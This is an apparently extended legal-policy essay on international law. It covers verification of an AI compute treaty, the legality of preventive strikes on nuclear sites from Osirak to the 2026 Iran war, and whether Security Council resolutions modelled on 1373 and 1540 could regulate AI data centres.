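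The comparison with a chemical plant fails partly because chips have so many legitimate uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous. But Tucker, in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, notes that many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses too, which is why the OPCW also inspects commercial plants. Chlorine, for example, is an ordinary industrial chemical that Syria used as a weapon. Still, a laboratory can identify a chemical from a sample, and no equally reliable test exists for a dangerous model. A treaty that limited compute would avoid some of this difficulty, because inspectors could measure the size of a training run without judging the result.

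Delay would matter more when inspecting a data centre than a chemical site. Nerve agents and mustard gas can leave traces for years, and investigators found traces of both in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after an attack. A developer with five days' warning could delete its logs and send the weights abroad. The OPCW's exit monitoring would not stop this, because it covers vehicles and not network connections, and an employee could walk out with a storage drive in a pocket. An AI treaty would need to require that records be preserved from the moment of notice, and probably from long before. It would also have to change the rule that lets a host log off its computers, because inspectors would need to examine them.

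Recruiting AI inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that the OPCW and the IAEA pay their inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI inspection procedures to need constant revision, because the technology changes much faster than chemical weapons do.

One proposal is for unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another and fear of retaliation would be reduced. But states would first have to accept continuous monitoring of their chips, electricity and cloud services, and agree on which patterns would justify an inspection.

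## Armed strikes on nuclear sites, 1981 to 2026

Some governments have bombed suspected weapons programmes instead of relying on inspectors. Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and on 28 February 2026 they began a wider war against the country. The Security Council authorised none of these attacks, so their legality depends on whether they were self-defence.

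### What counts as self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member state. The right is individual or collective, so one state may help defend another that is attacked and asks for help. A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately and may continue only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

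Self-defence is most clearly lawful against an attack that has already begun. Many governments also accept anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is about to happen. They argue that the word "inherent" in Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves an older customary right to act before being attacked. Stricter readers reply that Article 51 requires an attack to have occurred. Most lawyers on both sides reject preventive force, meaning force against a danger that is still distant or may never arise.

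The customary test for anticipatory self-defence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that carried supplies to rebels in British-ruled Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the boat on fire and sent it towards the falls. An American died in the raid. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later told Britain it had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force used also had to be reasonable and not excessive. Britain accepted this test but maintained that the raid had met it.

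Taken literally, the Caroline formula rules out almost any strike on a weapons programme, because a government that spends months planning an air raid has time to deliberate. Some lawyers therefore treat a threat as imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop it. This reading makes sense if the enemy has decided to attack and will soon be out of reach. But if no evidence of that decision were required, a state could strike any new weapon a rival was about to complete, and preventive force would in effect be lawful.

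Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if peaceful means could not deal with the attack. (This is separate from the plea of necessity, an excuse for breaking an obligation that most lawyers think cannot justify force.) In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found American measures unnecessary partly because they began months after El Salvador had beaten back the rebel offensive that the United States said it was responding to. Proportionality limits the operation to what is needed to end the attack. The defender may use more force than the attacker did, but a border raid would hardly justify overthrowing the government responsible.

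### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections, while Israel had not joined the treaty.

Israel told the Security Council that it had performed an elementary act of self-preservation. It said Iraq intended to make plutonium for bombs, had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, and had continued the reactor project despite years of Israeli diplomacy. Israel also expected the reactor to start operating within months, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. But that deadline was for fueling the reactor, and Iraq was still years from having a bomb. Israel also did not show that Iraq had decided to use one.

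On 19 June 1981, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487*. In it, the Council strongly condemned Israel's attack on Iraq as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations", but imposed no sanctions. According to Palquest, an online encyclopaedia of the Palestine question, the Council also called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of this kind and considered Iraq entitled to redress.

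The Council's members voted unanimously, but not all for the same reasons. Britain's ambassador found no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence, almost repeating Webster's words. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government objected solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her explanation left open whether a similar strike would be lawful after diplomacy had failed.

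But the United States also gave a broader reason, which former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane quotes in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026). The United States said there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that force against a state is not justified merely because that state could destroy another. On this view, even exhaustive diplomacy would not have made the raid lawful.

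It is still unclear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. The raid closed off one route to plutonium, and its defenders argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. By 1991 Iraq was nonetheless close to being able to build a weapon.

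The calutrons that inspectors chased in 1991 belonged to that secret programme. The IAEA had been visiting Osirak and could have detected at least some misuse of the reactor, but it knew nothing about the enrichment sites. Nobody can know what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor, so the raid may still have delayed an Iraqi bomb. But it seems to have made him more determined to get one and made his work much harder to detect.

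### Syria, 2007

Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007 but did not officially admit the strike until 2018. In April 2008 the United States published intelligence that identified the building as a reactor built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor.

Syria protested to the United Nations about the intrusion into its airspace, but the Security Council did not condemn anyone. North Korea was one of the few governments to criticise the attack openly. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, objected that Israel had bombed the site before his inspectors could examine it.

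The reaction was muted largely because of Syria's own conduct. The government denied that it had been building a reactor, which made it hard to protest the reactor's destruction, and it cleared the site before inspectors arrived. It had also failed to declare the project to the IAEA, whereas Iraq had declared Osirak. Other Arab governments had little wish to defend a secret reactor.

Israel claimed no legal right to bomb the Al Kibar reactor at the time, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. Some writers treat their silence as a sign that states had come to tolerate preventive strikes, but these governments may have been relieved that the reactor was gone without thinking the attack lawful.

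### Iran, June 2025

Israel began striking Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA Board's non-compliance finding. The targets included nuclear facilities, missile sites and people Israel linked to a weapons programme. In *Letter dated 13 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, Iran's ambassador Iravani (2025) called the operation an act of aggression against cities, peaceful nuclear facilities, scientists and civilians.

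*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025) presented the Council with Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar's defence of the operation. Sa'ar wrote that reliable intelligence had shown Iran speeding up secret work on nuclear weapons, and that Israel had used its "last window of opportunity" after diplomacy failed. He also cited the hundreds of missiles Iran fired at Israel in April and October 2024, its support for armed groups around Israel, and its leaders' calls for Israel's destruction. He described the fighting as part of an ongoing armed conflict.

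Sa'ar was therefore making two separate claims, and the evidence for an imminent attack was thin. The intelligence was secret, and American agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Sa'ar also warned that Iran planned to make 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. That plan was a serious threat, but it was much better evidence of a future danger than of an imminent attack. The non-compliance finding added little support, since a breach of inspection duties is not an armed attack.

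The claim that Israel was already under attack had more support. *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, published by legal scholars in Just Security in 2026, does not accept that the June operation met the test of imminence, but considers it part of Israel's defence against a continuing attack by Iran and the armed groups it backed. It notes that Michael Schmitt, a prominent scholar of the law of war, was open to defending the operation as anticipatory self-defence. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* accuses the critics of reading the facts selectively and confusing the law with their political hopes.

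One difficulty for the continuing-attack argument is how far Iran was involved in its allies' operations. The International Court of Justice has held that a state can commit an armed attack by sending armed groups or being substantially involved in sending them, but not merely by supplying weapons or logistical support. Iran's own two missile attacks had taken place at least eight months earlier, and both had followed Israeli strikes on Iranians or their allies.

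The United States joined the strikes on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), it said it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity, after Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. It did not claim that an Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. In Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran* (2025), Finucane objected that the American government had not identified the armed attack on Israel to which it was responding.

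The Council passed no resolution on the June strikes. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and said that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. The BRICS group, whose members include Iran, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law and the Charter.

### The war of 2026

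The attack of 28 February 2026 had much broader aims. According to the American government, these included destroying Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and preventing Iran from ever having nuclear weapons. The attackers also targeted the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) reported strikes on the Natanz nuclear site on 1 and 21 March, and another on 17 March that hit a structure 350 metres from the working Bushehr power plant.

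In the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Michael Waltz, the American ambassador, invoked the self-defence of both the United States and Israel. He wrote that the operation was the latest stage of an ongoing conflict and that Iran had rejected a diplomatic settlement. He argued that any judgment about how imminent the threat was had to consider decades of hostile conduct, going back to the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran.

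Israel sent its own letter the same day. According to Meletis (2026), in *The attack on Iran at the UN*, Israel also relied on an ongoing conflict, and added that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes would soon have advanced too far for Israel to defend itself effectively.

These claims were harder to sustain than they had been in June. Israel and Iran had stopped fighting under a ceasefire that month, and Israel and Hamas had reached another in October. By most accounts, the June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, which made an imminent nuclear threat less plausible. Shortly before the war, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not enriching uranium but was trying to regain the ability to do so.

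It is also doubtful that the two governments had exhausted diplomacy. Omani mediators had said technical talks between Iran and the United States would continue the following week. The Just Security article adds that the United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal, and reports that the attackers chose the date because they saw a chance to kill Khamenei.

### How other states responded

The Council met on the day the war began, and Iran Watch's *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* (2026) summarizes the meeting. Iran's ambassador said that the attack met none of the criteria for self-defence and that Iran would now exercise its own right under Article 51. China condemned the use of force and noted that the strikes came during negotiations. Pakistan called the strikes unwarranted. Colombia's delegate said no state could claim a right to attack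 another to change its government, and warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence.

Many Western governments were more sympathetic. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, while Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand avoided judging its legality. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was not the time to lecture allies whose goals Germany largely shared. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation did not comply with international norms but said it was justified for global security. Spain and Italry rejected its legality, and France criticised it. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

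The Council's main vote in the first two weeks concerned Iran's subsequent attacks on states across the region. Iran said it would target only American bases and assets. On 11 March the Council passed resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, and rejected a Russian draft. According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the resolution condemned Iran's attacks on seven neighbouring countries, including attacks on residential areas.

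Governments could vote for that resolution without accepting the American and Israeli case, because an unlawful attack on Iran would not entitle Iran to hit homes in other countries. The United States could also have vetoed any condemnation of its own strikes. A vote the next day did not settle the legality of the war either. Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026) reported that Russia and China tried to block a discussion of the committee that oversees UN sanctions on Iran and lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions.

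### The argument from an ongoing conflict

Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest American defence in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, which the department published on 21 April 2026. He argued that Iran's earlier attacks had already started an armed conflict, under way since at least June 2025, and he explicitly did not rely on an imminent attack. In his view, the ceasefire had only paused the conflict, because both sides kept preparing to fight and had not agreed to a lasting peace. He wrote that during an ongoing conflict, a state need not show again that each operation is necessary and proportionate or that an attack is imminent. He added that the American operations were necessary and proportionate anyway, given the scale of the threat.

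Finucane replied in *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (Just Security, 2026) that Rubinstein had confused two bodies of law. One governs how states fight once a conflict exists, and can apply after the capture of a single soldier. The other governs whether a state may use force at all. Russia and Ukraine, for example, had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but this did not make Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 lawful.

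Rubinstein relied mainly on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. Egan said that a state already lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess whether an attack is imminent before every action. He was not discussing wars between states, and he did not say that necessity and proportionality no longer apply. Under American policy published the same year, they still apply when force affects another state's rights. Rubinstein also claimed that nobody had announced an end to the June war, which is difficult to reconcile with President Trump's declaration that it had officially ended.

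Even if the conflict had continued, the argument would depend on the United States and Israel having entered it lawfully. If the June 2025 strikes were illegal, they could not have created a right to attack again eight months later. Otherwise any state could start an unlawful war, accept a ceasefire, and lawfully resume fighting whenever it chose. Rubinstein tried to avoid this problem by dating the start of the conflict to earlier Iranian attacks, but he identified no Iranian attacks between the June ceasefire and February.

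His most persuasive argument is that the right of self-defence cannot sensibly require a state to wait until a declared enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, since by then it may be too late to defend anyone. States also develop these weapons in secret, so the intended victim may get no second warning. These are good reasons not to apply the Caroline formula too rigidly, but they do less to justify attacking a country that had no nuclear weapon, was not enriching uranium and was still negotiating.

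International law experts quoted in DZRH's *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's aggression over decades* found no evidence of an imminent Iranian threat. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, disputes the view that the strikes have no plausible legal basis. Julian Ku, a law professor quoted in a Just Security article, complains that the law divides strikes into lawful and unlawful and leaves little room to distinguish between very different uses of force. His criticism of the law is fair, but it doesn't really show that the war was lawful.

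### Whether practice has changed the rule

Customary law can change when enough states act differently and accept the new conduct as lawful. The strikes on nuclear sites provide little evidence of either. Israel and the United States carried out all the strikes considered here, and neither asked other governments to recognise a general right to destroy a distant threat. Israel claimed in 2025 and 2026 that the danger was imminent or the conflict already under way, and the United States relied on an existing conflict. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the general rule, even if the exception does not apply.

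Silence is also weak evidence of agreement. The UN's International Law Commission accepts that a failure to react can show agreement, but only if states were able to react and the circumstances called for it. States clearly were able to react in 2025 and 2026, and many objected. Several Western governments avoided the legal question, and Belgium's foreign minister supported the operation while conceding that it broke the rules. Their reactions resemble the Western response to NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, which many people considered illegal but morally justified.

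A Just Security article raises another possible explanation, the old idea that a state may do whatever its survival requires, but rejects it as too open to abuse. The International Court of Justice left some room for this idea in 1996, when it declined to decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its very survival were at stake. Israel's fear of Iran is easy to understand, and the Council had done little to relieve it. But a right of self-preservation would leave each government to judge its own danger, and Iran could claim the same right against Israel.

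Most states therefore still seem to reject preventive force, and the ban on it survives. It would also apply to a government that bombed a data centre over a future AI danger. But the willingness to enforce the ban has weakened. In 1981 the United States joined the condemnation of Israel's raid, whereas in 2025 and 2026 it took part in the bombing and could block any condemnation in the Council. If governments keep stretching the words "imminent" and "ongoing" and their allies say nothing, the ban may formally remain but prohibit very little.

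## Security Council resolutions that bind every state

The Security Council can act against a distant danger without using force, by ordering every state to change its own laws. Such an order binds even states that nobody has accused of wrongdoing, most of which had no vote on it. The Council first did this in 2001, against terrorism, and again in 2004, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and smugglers. A treaty takes years to negotiate and binds only the states that join it, so these two resolutions are the obvious model for anyone who wants worldwide rules on AI quickly.

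### From one conflict to all states

Until 2001 the Council mostly gave orders about particular conflicts, such as when it disarmed Iraq. In the 1990s it expanded its activities to governing territories, setting up criminal courts, marking borders and deciding compensation. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argues that these activities were still tied to restoring order after a conflict in a specific place.

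On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373 under Chapter VII. It ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of terrorists, deny them safe haven, and help other states investigate them. The duties are not tied to a particular country or group and have no end date. The Council took several of them from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified, so almost every government became bound by rules it had not yet accepted. The Council did not define terrorism, and some governments have since used their new counter-terrorism laws against political opponents.

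A committee of the Council receives reports on what states have done to carry out resolution 1373. Its staff also visit countries, but only if the government agrees.

### Keeping weapons from non-state groups

Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) explains that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons do not cover individuals and sub-state groups. This gap became more alarming in early 2004, when the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

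The Security Council responded on 28 April with *Resolution 1540* (2004), also adopted unanimously under Chapter VII. States may not support any non-state actor that tries to develop, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. A non-state actor is any individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities the resolution covers. States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from doing these things, helping with them or financing them. They must also control related materials by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders, and licensing exports with checks on the final user.

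Governments kept considerable freedom. Their laws must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the Council did not draft them or set a minimum penalty. The Council also specified that the resolution does not change any state's rights or obligations under the main weapons treaties, so the five recognised nuclear powers gave up none of their arsenals by voting for it.

### Reports without inspectors

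The 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, monitors how states carry out the resolution. It has no right to enter a laboratory, question an official or demand a document, and it does not investigate suspected violations. It is doubtful whether states even have a duty to report, because the Council "decides" that they must pass laws and control materials but only "calls upon" them to report, a phrase it normally uses for requests.

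Most states have reported anyway. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), 185 of the 193 UN members had reported by November 2025, and eight still had not, 21 years after the deadline for first reports. Only 39 states had submitted voluntary plans for carrying out the resolution. Over the previous year, the Committee and its experts had visited four states, all by invitation, to help them write or review such plans. Reporting tends to stop after the early submissions. States have submitted 539 first and additional reports, fewer than three for each state that has reported, and in one recent year only two states sent additional information.

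These figures measure paperwork much better than control of weapons. A state can report an excellent export law but have no port staff who can recognise a centrifuge part. The Committee carried out comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022. In the latest, it found significant progress, but it still describes full implementation as a long-term task. Another review is due by December 2027, and the Committee has started updating the tables in which it records each state's measures.

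The United States wants the Committee's experts to have less supervision, while Russia wants them under the Committee's strict direction, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Any member of the Committee can block the experts' proposals, and the United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. In March 2026, only six of the nine expert posts were filled.

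Resolution 1540 has probably helped most in countries that were willing to act but lacked laws or expertise. It does little about a government that passes the required law and then ignores it.

### How the threat to the peace widened

The Council could impose these duties only because it had broadened what counts as a threat to the peace, a finding that lets it use its Chapter VII powers. In 1945 most governments took the term to mean war between states. The Council applied it in 1966 to white minority rule in Rhodesia, in 1992 to the famine and fighting in Somalia, and in 1993 to the overthrow of Haiti's elected president. In January 1992 its members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could also threaten peace.

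All of those findings concerned events in a named country. In resolutions 1373 and 1540, the Council instead found that a type of conduct was a threat to the peace, wherever it might occur in future. Resolution 1373 covers any act of international terrorism, and resolution 1540 covers the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Resolution 2177, of 18 September 2014, went further and applied the term to a disease, determining that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. The vote was unanimous, and about 130 states co-sponsored the text. But the Council did not expressly invoke Chapter VII, and it mostly called on states to lift travel restrictions and send doctors and supplies. The resolution is good evidence that a threat need not come from a human enemy, but weaker evidence that the Council could force measures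 on an unwilling state for such a reason, since the affected countries wanted the help.

The range of threats the Council recognizes has not widened steadily. In 2020 it found only that the Covid-19 pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from Chapter VI. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change and security that twelve members supported. Neither text set a legal limit on what may count as a threat, and the Council could probably find that advanced AI is one. The legal basis would be strongest if the Council tied that finding to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, which it has already found to be threats.

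### May the Council legislate?

Many governments objected to the draft of resolution 1540 at the Council's open debate in April 2004. India warned that lawmaking by the Council, backed by Chapter VII, could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. It also refused to accept outside standards on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. Indonesia said that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, doubted that a body in which five nuclear powers held vetoes was the right one to oversee non-proliferation.

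A year after the invasion of Iraq, governments also worried that a finding under Chapter VII would later serve as an excuse to attack a state that had not passed the required laws. The sponsors replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) likewise notes that the resolution does not authorise force, and that the Council could act faster than treaty negotiators usually do. Pakistan voted for the final text.

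Scholars were divided too. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed resolution 1373 in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002). He thought the Council could supply needed law that treaty-making was too slow to produce, if it used the new power prudently. The lawyer Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers. In his view, the Charter lets the Council deal with specific situations, while general duties with no end date belong in treaties.

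Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, took a position between them. He identified Council legislation by the general and abstract duties it imposes, and considered it lawful if the Council first finds a threat to the peace. But he thought the duties must be proportionate to the threat and would work only if they reflected what states in general were willing to accept. He also acknowledged that this was a large change, since lawyers had long agreed that no international legislature existed.

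Articles 39 and 41 support the Council's lawmaking better than Article 25, which its defenders usually cite to answer the objection about consent. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", without requiring that the threat come from one country, and Article 41 gives only examples of what the Council may order. In Article 25, every member agreed to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", so the article does not give the Council a power to legislate if the rest of the Charter does not.

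Later practice has also strengthened the Council's position. The Council renewed the 1540 Committee's mandate in 2022 by another unanimous resolution under Chapter VII. India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, a year after its objections. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that in February 2026 India trained officials from nine other countries in carrying out resolution 1540. India may have complied only because it agrees that terrorists should not have nuclear weapons, without accepting the Council as a legislature. Governments could resist much harder if the Council legislated on something they wanted for themselves.

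### Who can tell the Council it has gone too far

The Charter limits what the Council may order, but it does not assign any court to enforce those limits. Judges have had to decide how far they can review a Council decision when its legality arises in a case about something else.

The International Court of Justice gave the first major ruling in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. The General Assembly had ended South Africa's mandate to govern the territory, and in 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. South Africa argued that the Council's decision bound no one. The Court disagreed, holding that Article 25 is not confined to enforcement under Chapter VII. Whether a resolution binds states depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and other circumstances. Under this test, the Council could have bound states in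 its Ebola resolution without mentioning Chapter VII, but it would have needed firmer language.

The Court also said in the Namibia opinion that it had no power of judicial review over other UN bodies, but it examined South Africa's objections because it needed to answer them. Opponents of Council legislation still quote Gerald Fitzmaurice, a dissenting judge, who wrote that states had set up the Council "to keep the peace, not to change the world order".

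Libya tried to use the Court against the Council in 1992. The United States and Britain wanted it to surrender two suspects in the bombing that killed 270 people when an airliner was destroyed over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya relied on a treaty that allowed it to try the men itself. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed sanctions. The Court then refused, by eleven votes to five, to order temporary protection for Libya. Its preliminary view was that Libya had to obey the resolution and that, under Article 103, this duty prevailed over the treaty. The Court did not rule on whether the resolution was valid. In 1998 it decided that the case could continue, but the parties ended it by agreement in 2003 without a judgment on the merits.

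In *Tadić* (1995), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed whether the Security Council had the power to create it. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, argued that the Council did not. The appeal judges held that they could examine this because their authority to try him depended on it. They found that the Charter does not place the Council above the law, and that the Council has political discretion to find a threat to the peace but must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. They upheld the tribunal's creation because there was plainly an armed conflict and Article 41 allows measures it does not list.

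The European Court of Justice made the decision that hurt the Council most. In October 2001 a Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets under a regulation. He had no hearing and did not see the evidence. In 2008 the court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because it violated his rights to defend himself, to go to court and to keep his property. The court left the regulation in force against him for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

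Gordon, in *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy*, interprets a series of European rulings as finding that some of the Council's enforcement measures conflict with international law. That overstates *Kadi*, where the judges insisted that they were reviewing a European law and not the resolution it implemented. The practical effect was still considerable, because if a court forbids a government to carry out a Council order, the order has no effect in that country, even if it remains valid under international law. In 2009, the Council created an ombudsperson to hear requests from people who wanted to be removed from the sanctions list.

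States can also act together in refusing to obey. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop enforcing the sanctions on Libya in September unless the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in a neutral country. They agreed in August to hold one in the Netherlands. The refusal was legally questionable, but it changed the two governments' position faster than six years of litigation had.

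### A resolution on AI data centres

If the Council found that the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors threatened the peace, it could adopt a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540. Its duties would bind every state but matter most to those that host large data centres, perhaps ones with more than 20,000 advanced chips. The table compares some possible duties with what the Council has ordered before.

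| Duty on the host state | Closest precedent | How new it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid non-state groups to use AI to build weapons of mass destruction | Resolution 1540 | Largely required already |
| Register large data centres and their chips, and protect model weights from theft | The duty in 1540 to account for and guard weapons materials | A modest extension |
| License exports of AI chips and check the final user | Export controls in 1540 | A modest extension |
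| Make cloud companies identify their customers | Controls on terrorist financing in 1373, and a 2017 order to collect data on airline passengers | A modest extension |
| Cut off named developers from computing power | The al-Qaeda sanctions list | New in subject, familiar in form |
| Stop licensed companies from training models above a compute limit | None that applies to all states | New |
| Limit the government's own AI projects | Weapons orders to Iraq, North Korea and Iran | New as a general duty |
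| Admit international inspectors | Orders to Iraq, North Korea and Syria | New as a general duty |

Some AI chips may already fall under resolution 1540. Its definition of related materials includes equipment on a national control list that "could be used for the design" of a banned weapon, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. This reading is probably too broad, since scientists could use almost any computer to help design a weapon. But officials are starting to discuss the connection. Semiconductors and AI were among the main topics at a forum on export controls and resolution 1540 that Japan and the Philippines held in March 2026, according to UNODA.

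Companies would have to do much of the work. The logistics firm DHL told the UN's 1540 staff that it checks shipments, customers and suppliers against sanctions lists. A host state could similarly require cloud providers to check who is renting thousands of chips. Providers would find it harder to tell what a customer was doing with the chips, because a dangerous training run and a harmless one can look alike from outside. If a Council committee listed a developer, European courts would probably expect the developer to receive reasons and a hearing, as they did for Kadi.

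The definition of a non-state actor would be a bigger problem. A company that trains a frontier model under a government licence could claim to be acting under that state's lawful authority, and so fall outside any ban copied from Resolution 1540. A host government could then exempt its leading developers by licensing them, and the ban would not cover the government's own laboratories in any case. Changing the definition to include licensed companies would close the gap, but a resolution aimed at terrorists and smugglers would then also restrict national industries.

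A general cap on training would therefore go well beyond the precedents of Resolutions 1373 and 1540, which mainly suppress things that almost every government already wanted to suppress. A cap would stop lawful research with large commercial value, and a state could argue under Talmon's test that a licensing system would deal with the danger with less of a burden. The Council would need strong evidence that licensing would not do so.

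Requiring inspections would be an even larger step. Hou (2023) counts the resolutions against migrant smuggling as Council legislation. In one of them, from 2015, the Council let states inspect suspicious ships off Libya without the flag state's consent, provided they had first tried in good faith to get it. But those inspections took place on the high seas, and the permission lasted only a year at a time. The Council has never ordered all states to open buildings on their territory to inspectors. A resolution could more plausibly ask host states to invite experts, as states do now under Resolution 1540, but this would leave out the governments that most needed a visit.

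A fixed compute limit would also become less effective over time. If the computing power needed to produce the same model halved each year, developers would need about 3% of the original amount after five years and could stay far below the limit. The Council would have to keep lowering the limit, and any permanent member could veto each change. The Council could hand the updates to a committee, but its sanctions committees decide by consensus, so any of the fifteen members could block them.

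## The Security Council's debates on artificial intelligence

The Security Council could probably order states to control their AI data centres, but so far it has only discussed AI. It has held five main meetings on the subject since July 2023, and no resolution on AI appears to have followed. The meetings have at least led governments to state publicly how much outside control they would accept. In September 2026 the United States rejected international control of AI altogether.

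### The first three meetings

Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, while it held the rotating presidency. The briefers were UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, according to China Daily (2023). Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* reported that China's ambassador wanted the UN to coordinate work on guiding principles, and that the United States warned against using AI to repress people.

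The United States convened the second meeting on 19 December 2024. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* reports that Guterres asked for "international guard-rails" and Russia warned against Western-led rules. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed a network of research centres that would pool countries' resources and set norms for developing AI responsibly.

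South Korea held an open debate on 24 September 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, he added that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would not harm people. Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. In November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating one.

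Members have also met informally. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) mentions a meeting on AI and hate speech that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023. None of these discussions required the permanent members to agree. No permanent member can veto a decision to hold a formal meeting, because the decision is procedural.

In a joint statement on 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised to "remain seized" of AI's implications for the Council's work but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, attributes this caution to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. France was the only permanent member among the four states, which together had four of the nine votes needed for a resolution.

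### The warnings of September 2026

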